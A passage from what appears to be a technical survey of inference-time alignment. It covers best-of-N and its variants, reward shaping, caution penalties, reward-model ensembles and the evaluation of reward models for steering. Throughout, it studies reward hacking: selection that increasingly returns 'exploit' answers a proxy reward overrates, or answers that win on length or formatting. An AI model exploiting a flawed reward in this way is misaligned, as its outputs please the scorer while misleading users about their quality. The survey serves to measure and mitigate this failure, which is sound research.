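1. Sample N answers and score them.
2. Choose τ so that the weights of these answers average 1.
3. Go through a second batch of N answers and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (R_max − τ)/β. Return the first accepted answer.
4. If the decoder accepts none, return one more ordinary sample.

The table shows the target distribution for the example with three kinds of answers, where good answers make up 10% of the base model's output and exploits make up 0.1%.

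| β | Weight of a good answer | Weight of an exploit | Share of exploits | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.2% | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0.6% | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 9.9 | 11.9 | 1.2% | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 8.9 | 109 | 11% | 0.89 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 0 |

With β = 0.05, the average true reward is higher than with best-of-N or tilting at any strength. The decoder needs about 12 draws to accept an answer, and 64 draws are enough in 99.6% of cases. Increasing the number of draws from 64 to 1,024 hardly changes the output, because extra draws only bring it closer to a fixed target. Plain best-of-1,024 returned an exploit 64% of the time.

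This is why the guarantee survives a growing N. Once N exceeds roughly R_max/β, ignoring a logarithmic factor, the true reward falls short of a desirable distribution's by at most a constant times

√C × ε + β × C + ε²/β

where C is that distribution's coverage coefficient. The second term is the cost of too much caution and the third the cost of too little. Setting β to ε/√C makes the total proportional to √C × ε, which matches the limit for every method that samples and scores. The true reward can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it cannot drop below that level. Users rarely know C or ε, however, so they have to find β by testing, and the last row of the table shows that a very small β gives no protection.

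Caution reduces accuracy when the right answer is rare. Suppose one answer in a thousand solves a hard problem, and the reward model correctly gives it 1 and all others 0. Best-of-1,024 returns it 64% of the time, while InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.05 returns it 2% of the time, however many samples it draws.

Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on the 12 combinations of reward model and task for which they had run best-of-8,192. It had a higher average than best-of-N in 8 of them, but only for OASST on GSM8K did the margins of error not overlap. In that combination, best-of-N had cut accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism left it 0.9% above the base model's, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers picked its best β but not the best N. They suspect that the gains were small because every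 answer was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen N is already close to optimal in that case.

### Reshaping the reward

Bounding the reward also caps the weight of rare answers. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, tilting can favour one answer over another by a factor of at most k = exp(λB). *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* identifies the bounded reward that would produce the highest average score on the original reward model. It is a step function that gives B to every answer scoring above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold varies by prompt and equals the average original score of the steered output.

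In the example with three kinds of answers, a bound of k = 1,000 puts the threshold between the ordinary and the good answers. Good answers and exploits then get the same reward, so an exploit's extra 0.1 points no longer matter. Exploits make up 1% of the output, and the average true reward is 0.99. With k = 10,000, the threshold rises above the good answers' score, and exploits make up 91% of the output. The step protects against extreme scores only if the bound is tight enough, and one cannot tell from the scores how tight it must be.

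In practice, a sudden step is too sensitive to small scoring differences, so the paper replaces it with a smooth S-shaped curve. It estimates the threshold from ten sampled answers per prompt. With ARGS and 8-billion-parameter language models, this added about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token answer that took 14 seconds to generate.

Shaping raised ARGS's average reward in all four test settings, for example from 3.26 to 3.40 and from 2.97 to 3.29, but the same reward model both steered the text and scored it. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated the shaped version better than or equal to the unshaped one in 66.8% of comparisons, averaged over ARGS and Controlled Decoding. The researchers set the steering strength just below the point at which unshaped decoding began to deteriorate, so the main results show a modest gain but provide little evidence that shaping limits the damage at higher strengths.

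### Best-of-Tails: adjusting the caution to the prompt

Hsu and colleagues argue that how cautiously the decoder should select depends on how the scores are distributed near the top. If many answers score close to the maximum, selecting harder gains little and mostly exposes the output to scoring errors. The decoder has to select aggressively to return a high-scoring answer when high scores are rare. Their method, Best-of-Tails, therefore moves between the exponential rule of soft best-of-N and a linear rule like that of InferenceTimePessimism.

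For scores between 0 and 1, each sampled answer gets the weight

[1 + (α − 1) r/β]^(1/(α − 1))

The weight approaches an exponential function of the score as α goes to 1 and is linear in the score at α = 2. With β = 0.2, an answer that scores 1 gets 12 times the weight of an answer that scores 0.5 when α is close to 1, 2.4 times at α = 1.5, and 1.7 times at α = 2.

To choose α, the decoder takes the K highest scores, with K about the square root of N, and divides the next score's distance from the maximum by each of their distances. The average logarithm of these ratios, κ, is called the Hill estimator. If the top three answers to one prompt score 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 below the maximum and the fourth scores 0.2 below, κ is 1.7. If the top three answers to another prompt score 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19 below and the fourth again scores 0.2 below, κ is 0.17. The decoder then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),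 where κ₀ is the median κ over many prompts. With κ₀ = 0.5, α is 1.77 for the first prompt and 1.25 for the second.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 samples. As the number of samples grew, the performance of Best-of-N and soft best-of-N often peaked and then declined, while that of InferenceTimePessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than InferenceTimePessimism and did not decline afterwards.

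Part of that advantage may come from the formula used for the linear rule. The exact chi-squared solution has a threshold that removes low-scoring answers, but Hsu and colleagues leave it out. Without the threshold, an answer with a score of 1 can get at most twice the weight of an answer with a score of 0.5. If the experiments used this version of InferenceTimePessimism, that limit alone would make it level off early.

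The estimate of κ is also noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and scores that form several clusters can distort it. More fundamentally, κ depends only on the proxy scores, so Best-of-Tails would choose the same α for the two prompts at the start of this section, which have identical scores but opposite truths.

### Caution: penalising unfamiliar answers

InferenceTimePessimism limits the weight of every rare answer, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge it. *From Curiosity to Caution* calls this too conservative and instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that look unfamiliar.

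The penalty comes from a small network, the predictor. Given a prompt and an answer, it predicts the reward model's internal representation of them. It trains only on answers that the base model normally gives, so its errors should be small on familiar answers and larger on unusual ones. The decoder standardises the reward and the prediction error, subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward, and returns the answer with the highest result. Training requires prompts but no labels, and computing the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the answer.

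The predictor needs to reproduce the reward model's representations of typical answers but not of unusual ones. A larger predictor was more accurate overall but gave slightly lower final accuracy, because it also reproduced the representations of unusual answers. Predicting the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representations lowered accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9%.

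The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K training problems. Each cell shows accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward and caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

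Caution greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K, although accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak. The middle row is the most informative because it leaves out the reward score. At N = 512, adding the reward to caution raised accuracy by 0.8 points on GSM8K, but lowered it by 1.8 points on MATH-500 and halved it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical tasks. Nearly all of the benefit came from preferring familiar answers, and on the two harder benchmarks, selection worked better without the reward score.

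Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. The prompt in the published examples asks for the final number after a special marker. In one example, a long, wrong answer without the marker ranked first out of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. An accuracy of 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains many multiple-choice questions, is also far below what guessing would achieve. This suggests that the reward model gave high rewards to answers that the automatic grader could not parse. If so, a simple format check might have recovered part of the lost accuracy.

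The penalty also favours the answers the base model gives most often. If the base model gets a problem wrong nine times out of ten, the penalty probably favours a wrong answer.

### HedgeTune: finding the turning point with true rewards

Developers who know the true quality of some answers can measure where the decline begins. Khalaf and colleagues do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune:

1. Collect answers that have both a proxy score and a true reward. The true rewards can come from an answer key or from a stronger judge that is too slow for everyday use.
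2. Replace each proxy score with its rank u among the base model's answers, from 0 to 1.
3. Find the steering strength at which the average true reward stops rising.

The average true reward of best-of-N is the integral of t(u) × N u^(N−1), where t(u) is the average true reward at rank u. Its derivative with respect to N is zero when

∫ t(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0

For soft best-of-N with a fixed N, the algorithm adjusts λ until the covariance between proxy rank and true reward is zero among the returned answers. Higher-ranked returned answers tend to be better below that λ and worse above it. A standard root-finding routine solves either equation. The routine relies on a single turning point, which is guaranteed under the conditions in the previous section.

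Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and λ. Best-of-Poisson, from the same paper, has only one, μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. The returned answer ranks below u with probability u × exp(μ(u − 1)), so its rank has the density

(μu + 1) exp(μ(u − 1))

The exponential factor tilts the distribution by rank with strength μ, and the factor in front changes the shape only slightly. For the same average rank, the KL divergences of Best-of-Poisson and the exact tilted distribution differ by at most 0.007. Best-of-Poisson needs μ + 1 samples on average.

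Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a proxy reward that was correct except that it reversed the order of the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with the tuned λ had a 10% higher true reward than plain best-of-N. They also experimented with small proxy reward models, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels. In this experiment, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached the peak true reward and stayed there as N grew.

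The labelled sample has to include the answers that cause the damage. In the three-type example, a sample of 200 answers has only an 18% chance of including an exploit, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000. Without an exploit in the sample, steering as strongly as possible would look best. A steering strength that is right on average can also be wrong for a particular prompt.

### Ensembles and calibrated pools

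Averaging several reward models reduces the errors they make independently, but not the errors they share. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but even the separately pretrained models shared some errors. If annotators prefer long answers, every reward model trained on their choices may learn that preference.

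*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* contains a formula for this limit. Suppose that m models judge which of two answers is correct. Each gives the correct answer a lead of 1 on average, with a standard deviation of σ, and any two models' leads have a correlation of η. If the leads follow a bell curve, the ensemble picks the correct answer with probability

Φ( √( m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses σ = 1.

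| Correlation | 1 model | 5 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 98.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 86% | 87% |

At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of models removes less than a fifth of the errors.

SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool) gives each model's score its own weight instead of averaging the scores equally. The pool can include reward models, the base model and other language models. A language model's score for an answer is the log-probability it assigns to that answer. The decoder adds up the weighted scores for each of the base model's samples and uses these totals to select one, either at random as in soft best-of-N or by taking the highest. A developer adjusts the weights step by step to raise the average true reward on a small set of labelled problems.

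Weights can be negative, so when a reward model is usually wrong, the pool can count its preference for an answer as evidence against that answer. The researchers showed this on multiple-choice science questions with images, using an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could control. When its accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the accuracy of guessing, the calibrated weight became negative and the pool's accuracy rose again.

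In a second experiment, four small language models jointly scored answers to GSM8K problems, with weights fitted on 200 labelled examples. One of the four wrote all the answers. The table shows average accuracy for 20 to 200 samples. The fourth column shows the most accurate of several best-of-N baselines, chosen after seeing the results.

| Model that writes the answers | Single answer | Pool, equal weights | Best baseline | Pool, calibrated |
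|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibrated weights clearly beat equal weights when any of the three weaker models wrote the answers. Much of the gain came from Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest model, which received by far the largest weight when either of the two weakest models wrote. None of these three calibrated pools matched a single answer from Phi-3.5-mini, so a user with access to all four models would do better to let Phi-3.5-mini write the answers.

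### What preference data alone can achieve

The remedies so far start from a given reward model. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when a developer can learn from labelled examples alone how to select good answers. In their setting, every answer is either acceptable or not, and the base model writes an acceptable one with probability at least γ. For each training prompt, the developer sees k of the model's answers and learns which are acceptable. The developer also knows a class of possible reward functions that includes the true one. The task is then to pick an acceptable answer to a new prompt from k fresh samples.

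Hanneke and colleagues prove that the task is learnable exactly when a number they call the alignment dimension is finite. Take d pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Suppose that no matter which answer in each pair we label acceptable and which unacceptable, some reward function in the class agrees with all the labels. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists. If it is infinite, there are always more pairs whose labels can't be inferred from the training data.

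Their algorithm learns to compare answers instead of scoring them. It trains a comparator on pairs with exactly one acceptable answer, then compares every sampled answer with every other and returns the one with the most wins. If the comparator is right whenever exactly one of the two answers is acceptable, an acceptable answer beats all the unacceptable ones, and an unacceptable answer has fewer wins because it can beat only other unacceptable ones.

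Learning a reward and then choosing the answer that maximises it can fail where comparing answers succeeds. Suppose that the possible answers to each prompt have a fixed order and are acceptable up to a hidden cut-off, which differs between prompts. The base model writes either the last acceptable answer or the first unacceptable one. Training cannot reveal the cut-off for a new prompt, so a learned yes-or-no reward is often wrong. But when both answers are among the samples, comparing them works because the earlier one is always acceptable. This argument applies only to yes-or-no rewards, since a graded score could rank earlier answers higher. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether graded rewards would be enough in general.

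Pessimism can fail too. Suppose every prompt has two answers, A and B. A is always acceptable and B only sometimes, except for one unknown prompt where the roles are reversed. A fully pessimistic learner accepts only answers that are acceptable under every reward function consistent with its data. For a new prompt, neither A nor B qualifies, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them, even though always picking A would be wrong for at most one prompt.

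The guarantee requires a very accurate comparator. If the base model is right 10% of the time and the developer wants at most 5% of selections to fail, the theorem requires 37 samples, or 666 comparisons per prompt. The proof also requires most tournaments to contain no mistakes, which means the comparator can err on no more than about one random pair in 27,000. A tournament with some mistakes can still select a correct answer, so real systems may not need this much accuracy. Still, the reward model in the ARGS experiments disagreed with people on about a quarter of its test pairs.

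The theory also assumes that the labels contain no errors and that new prompts resemble the training prompts. Under these conditions, preference data and a reasonable base model are enough, without a separate source of true rewards. In practice, human preference labels contain some errors. If annotators consistently accept confident but wrong answers, the comparator will learn to favour such answers, and more data from the same annotators will not reveal the mistake.

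## How can one tell beforehand whether a reward model is fit to steer?

The usual test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the share of answer pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people or an answer key marked as better. Random guessing gets 50%. The test takes little compute because it requires no text generation, but the result depends on the choice of pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy may be misleading if the pairs differ from the answers the reward model will score in use.

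### When accuracy predicts the gain

If the proxy and true rewards of the answers to a prompt are jointly normal with correlation ρ, pairwise accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. For any N, best-of-N then achieves a fraction ρ of the gain in true reward that it would achieve with a perfect scorer.

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 90% | 95% |

In this idealised case, accuracy would be enough to choose between reward models. Real scores can deviate from the ideal at the extremes. Steering pushes outputs toward those extremes, but typical test pairs rarely include them. Token-level decoders also score prefixes, which the test doesn't cover.

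Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the gain from optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model in turn supplied the true reward, and the other nine acted as proxies. Accuracy had a Kendall correlation of 0.66 with the share of the possible gain that best-of-N achieved, and 0.47 with the share that reinforcement learning achieved. These reward models differed only in the number of random label errors in their training data. Commercial and open reward models also differ in their biases, so accuracy is probably a weaker predictor in practice.

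A reward model's accuracy on mathematics test prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompts. For a fixed number of scored answers, more answers per prompt were generally better than more prompts. Calibration error was a poor predictor, with a correlation of only 0.17. Taking the test answers from the steered model brought no consistent benefit, so the source of the answers may matter less than *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* suggests.

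### Judging the output with the reward that steered it

Selecting answers by a score raises their average score even if the score is meaningless. If a reward model gave each answer a random number from a bell curve, best-of-16 would still raise the average reward by 1.8 standard deviations without improving quality. For the same reason, ARGS's reported gain may not reflect better answers.

Scoring the output with a second reward model is still partly circular if both models learned from the same comparisons, because they may share errors.

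### Policy accuracy and the Pref-LaMP study

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of token-level steering. They studied personalised reward models, which combine parameters shared by all users with a few fitted to one user's past choices. Steering is attractive here because training a separate language model for every user would be too expensive.

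They introduced a measure called policy accuracy. It is the share of pairs in which the decoder's whole scoring rule, and not just the reward model, ranks the preferred answer higher. For ARGS, an answer's score is

Σ_t [log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) + λ × r(y_t | x, y_<t)]

where r is the reward at token t.

The study used three datasets: Reddit summaries; PRISM, which contains chatbot conversations rated by people with varied preferences; and Pref-LaMP, which Rezk and colleagues built from the abstracts of research papers and their authors' own titles. The base models had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters for the summaries and 500 million to 7 billion for the other datasets. The reward models had 135 million or 500 million parameters.

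On the first two datasets, the Kendall correlation between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31. At these values, the two measures rank a pair of methods in the same order only 54–66% of the time. On the summaries, one method's reward model was 77% accurate, but the decoder's combined score was right in only 50–55% of pairs. The base model's probabilities, averaged over the answer's length, were right in 62–65%. Another method, LoRE, did well on both measures, with 83% and 81%.

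These correlations are rough because only eight methods had both figures for the summaries, and the main PRISM results use one test pair from each of 139 users, so each policy accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points.

Pref-LaMP includes each user's real title, so the generated text can be tested directly against it. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the generated title shares with the real one. The fourth column shows how often each method's reward model scored the steered title higher than the unsteered one.

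| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | Wins by its own reward | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | – | – | 45.5 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| MPU-Avg | 67.3% | 64.0% | 69.9% | 45.9 |
| One reward model for all users | 85.0% | 69.1% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| The same, averaging rewards over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 84.4% | 38.9 |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 72.1% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
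| Similar examples in the prompt | – | – | – | 48.9 |

Policy accuracy can't replace examining the output. The method with the highest policy accuracy produced much worse titles than the unsteered model. The three best reward methods produced titles of almost identical quality, although their reward accuracy differed by nearly 20 points. GenARM's reward model scored the steered title higher almost every time, even though these titles were slightly further from the real ones. Across all methods and model sizes, reward accuracy, policy accuracy and self-judged wins all correlated weakly and negatively with ROUGE-1, from −0.02 to −0.19.

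The best result at this size came from retrieving the user's most relevant examples and adding them to the prompt, without any reward model. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, this method scored 40.0, below the 41.4 of the best reward methods, but it overtook them at 3 billion parameters.

How the dataset was built may explain part of the mismatch. The rejected title in each pair is the real title of a similar paper by someone else, so a reward model can often reject it for not fitting the abstract, without recognizing the author's style. The three best reward methods also scored within 0.05 points of one another at every model size, which would be surprising if three different reward models had changed the text much.

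The findings may not carry over to other settings, because the reward models were small, the only generation task was writing titles, and ARGS was the only steering rule. ROUGE-1 also gives a low score to a good title that uses different words from the reference title.

Best-of-N gave better results on the title task from which Pref-LaMP derives. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) used this task and four other writing tasks, with word overlap between the output and the user's own text as the true reward. On the title task, a single reward model for all users did no better than random selection. Its scores were negatively correlated with the true rewards for 46% of prompts, so selection favoured the worse titles for those prompts.

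Zhang and He also trained a separate reward model for each user to predict both the score and its uncertainty. With 30 candidates, these models closed 51–84% of the gap between random and perfect selection, depending on the task. The comparison favours their method because the models learned to predict the same overlap measure used in the test. As a check, their theory suggests calculating the correlation between proxy and true rewards separately for each prompt. The expected gain from choosing among N candidates is roughly proportional to the average of these correlations times √ln N, so an average near zero predicts little gain from adding candidates.

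### Benchmarks based on best-of-N

Some benchmarks test how well the reward model chooses among several answers, as it would when steering. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives one correct answer and three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, so random guessing scores 25%. A smaller set of prompts has several correct answers and tests whether scores differ more between correct and incorrect answers than among correct ones, which matters for methods that use the size of the scores.

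To check the benchmark, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select from 16 answers on seven other tasks. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with average performance on these tasks (0.87), but they predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, so the benchmark is probably less useful for choosing between two good models.

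Yano and colleagues also used three of these reward models in their experiment with up to 8,192 answers. The three models rank in the same order on RewardBench 2 (78.4, 75.5 and 72.8) as they do in final accuracy in that experiment, but a single benchmark score could not reveal the collapse on some of the problems.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests for such declines directly. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all checked for correctness. It plots the quality of the answer the reward model selects for every number of candidates from 1 to 32. On programming problems, many reward models showed overoptimisation within this range.

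PPE also includes a baseline that prefers longer answers. On pairs of programs, it was right 31% of the time, so always choosing the shorter program would have been right about 69% of the time. Only one of the 15 reward models and language-model judges compared did better than always choosing the shorter program.

Frick and colleagues then fine-tuned the same language model with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 votes on the results. The benchmark's best measures correlated with these votes at about 0.77. Pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes better than the curves did, though the experiment tested fine-tuning, not steering. A reward model's scores on its weakest categories were more informative than its average score.

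Newer benchmarks cover more subjective tasks. *StoryAlign* (2026) has reward models choose among 16 stories and compares their choices with human rankings. Its own reward model selected the worse story in fewer than 30% of head-to-head comparisons. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.26 between its benchmark and best-of-16 results, compared with 0.09 for two older benchmarks. Both figures come from only six reward models, too few to distinguish either correlation from zero.

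### Right verdicts for unsound reasons

A reward model can choose the better answer for a reason unrelated to quality, such as the answer's use of bullet points. Generative reward models make this easier to detect because they write an explanation before giving a verdict. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each pair of answers in three benchmarks, using human annotators' comments where available. Gemini-3-Pro then judged whether each reward model's explanation identified the same decisive point as the reference. The table shows the share of correct verdicts whose explanations failed this check.

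| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37.9% | 16.2% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-chat | 24.9% | 13.9% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Gemini-3-Pro's low rates are another case of circular evaluation, since it wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. The first two rows are more informative. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ by less than one point in pairwise accuracy on all three benchmarks, but RRM-32B gave far more unsound explanations. A language model trained by reinforcement learning with Qwen3-14B as the reward model kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

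Lai and colleagues found that, across a small group of reward models, pairwise accuracy correlated with the results of reinforcement learning at only 0.22 to 0.38. The share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a sound explanation correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. However, they had trained some of these models to give sound explanations, and they did not test decoding. A model's written explanation may also differ from what determined its verdict. Unsound explanations are a useful warning sign in generative reward models, but the more common kind of reward model returns only a number, so it has no explanations to check.

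### A test procedure

Benchmarks can narrow the choice of reward model, but the gain also depends on the base model and the prompts. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, tried to predict it from four statistics of sampled answers, such as how much they varied. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.90 with measured gains on mathematics and programming. In an earlier version with 18 statistics, the correlation turned negative when the predictor had seen no programming tasks. It is therefore safer to measure the gain on the intended task:

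1. **Choose the prompts.** Collect prompts from the intended use and split them in two. Use one part to choose the settings and the other to report the result. With 300 prompts, a win rate has a margin of error of almost 6 points, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 1,070.
2. **Sample and score.** Generate a pool of answers to each prompt, several times larger than the largest N under consideration, and score them with the reward model.
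3. **Find the true quality.** Use answer keys or software tests where they exist. Otherwise, ask people, or use a judge built on a different model and different preference data. Show the judge the answers in random order and compare a sample of its verdicts with people's.
4. **Vary N.** If a pool has M answers, the one with the i-th highest score is the best of N random draws with probability C(M−i, N−1) / C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting true quality by these probabilities gives the whole curve without further sampling. With 64 answers, the eight highest-scoring ones account for 91% of what best-of-16 returns, so people can concentrate on those. A few random answers are also needed to estimate unsteered quality.
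5. **Vary λ.** For soft best-of-N, reweight the same pool. A token-level decoder has to generate new text at each λ, because steering changes every later prefix.
6. **Look for hidden declines.** Plot the curves separately for each type of prompt, and count the prompts on which quality falls as steering gets stronger.
7. **Check for spurious patterns.** At each setting, compare the length, formatting, opening sentences and most frequent phrases with those of unsteered answers. Test whether a rule that simply prefers longer or shorter answers does as well as the reward model.
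8. **Compare simple alternatives.** Include the unsteered model and the same model with good examples in its prompt. For token-level steering, also include best-of-N with the same amount of computation.

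## When does steering make sense if compute, data or model access is scarce?

How much steering helps a developer with few resources depends on which resource is scarce. The developer may lack the compute to fine-tune the language model, access to its weights, human preference data to train a reward model, or text in the users' language. Steering avoids fine-tuning the language model, and some methods work without its weights. Training the reward model still requires preference data, so a developer who has none can steer only with a reward model trained for another task or language.

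### What access each method needs

Every method needs a reward model that the user can run, but the methods differ in what they need from the language model. In the table, Energy-Based Decoding refers to Wang and colleagues' block-by-block decoder, which repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer.

| What the language model must provide | Methods |
|---|---|
| Complete answers | Best-of-N, soft best-of-N, InferenceTimePessimism |
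| Continuations of a given prefix | Blockwise selection, AdaSearch, Energy-Based Decoding |
| Next-token probabilities | ARGS, PARGS, Cascade Reward Sampling, GGRO |
| Next-token probabilities over the reward model's own vocabulary | GenARM, FaRMA |
| Internal activations and gradients | Plug and Play Language Models |

The first row needs only a service that returns text. The second also needs the service to continue an answer the user has begun, which some chat services do not allow. The other rows mostly need a model that users run on their own hardware. GGRO needs gradients too, but only from the reward model.

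ARGS and PARGS add a candidate token to the text and score the result, so the reward model can use its own tokenizer. GenARM multiplies the reward model's and language model's probabilities for each token. This works only if both models use the same tokens, but it lets a small reward model steer a much larger language model. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same rule to models that also process images. It notes that a developer can often fine-tune a model of 1 or 7 billion parameters but not one of 70 billion.

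Some decoding methods keep the weights frozen but still need to run inside the model's software. *SyRuP* (2026) is a method for making models follow their system prompt. It reranks the most likely tokens using a learned reward and the difference between the model's logits with the real system prompt and with a neutral one. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) attaches a small scoring head to a frozen recommendation model and reuses its internal representations.

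### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

Developers pay for fine-tuning once and for steering on every query. Fine-tuning becomes the cheaper option after

break-even number of queries = training cost / extra cost of steering per query

Rashid and colleagues estimated the extra computation for PARGS, which scores ten candidates for each token. With GPT-2 Large as the language model, scoring adds 4.3 times the base model's computation. With Llama-2-7B, which is about nine times larger, the same small reward model adds 0.47 times the base model's computation. Best-of-10 generates nine extra answers, so it adds 9 times the base model's computation regardless of the model's size, not counting the scoring.

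The PARGS estimates assume that the reward model processes only one new token per candidate. Deng and Raffel's one-directional reward model can do this by storing its computations for earlier tokens. For these two language models, Rashid and colleagues used DeBERTa-v3-large, which must process the whole text again for each candidate because it reads in both directions and a new token can change the representation of every earlier one. If the text averages 250 tokens during decoding, the overhead with Llama-2-7B is about 117 times the base computation, rather than the estimated 0.47 times. A GPU can process those tokens in parallel, so the waiting time grows much less than the computation.

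For a rough break-even calculation, suppose a developer fine-tunes the 7-billion-parameter model with DPO instead of steering it, using 100,000 pairs of answers. Each answer has 300 tokens and follows a 100-token prompt, which makes 80 million tokens. Training on a token takes about four times as much computation as generating one, because DPO runs the model forwards and backwards and also runs a frozen copy. The training therefore takes about as much computation as generating 320 million tokens.

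| Steering method | Extra computation per answer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Ten candidates per token, small one-directional reward model | 0.47 times | 2.3 million queries |
| Ten candidates per token, one-directional reward model 43% as large as the language model | 4.3 times | 250,000 queries |
| Best-of-10 | 9 times | 120,000 queries |
| Ten candidates per token, small reward model that reprocesses the text | 117 times | 9,100 queries |

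A research group with a few thousand prompts would save computation with any of these methods, while a popular chatbot could pass most of the break-even points within a day. In practice, fine-tuning may break even sooner than the table shows, because GPUs usually run less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time than when they train. Methods that score all candidates in one pass delay the break-even point. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, names FaRMA and an earlier method called ARM as examples. With a small one-directional reward model, a single pass would reduce the overhead from 0.47 to about 0.05.

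The break-even number applies to each fine-tuned version separately. Suppose a company has 50 customers with different preferences, each sending 2,000 queries a month. Fine-tuning a separate model for one customer would take five years to break even with best-of-10. Switching to a new base model also restarts the count, but a reward model trained on human comparisons can often steer the new model without being retrained.

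Fine-tuning methods that need less compute weaken the case for steering. Adapter methods train a small set of added weights and leave the original weights unchanged. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that adapters need much less compute, though they still require training data and access to the model. Rashid and colleagues used adapters for their own DPO baselines, including the 7-billion-parameter one, on a server whose GPUs had 24 to 40 GB of memory. A group that can train a reward model for PARGS may therefore be able to fine-tune the language model as well.

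### Waiting time and memory

Two methods that use the same total computation can take very different amounts of time to respond. A server with spare capacity can generate all ten answers for best-of-10 at once, so the user waits only for the longest. Energy-Based Decoding makes 12 revisions in sequence, each rewriting about half the answer on average. Even with unlimited GPUs, the user would wait roughly as long as it takes to generate seven answers one after another.

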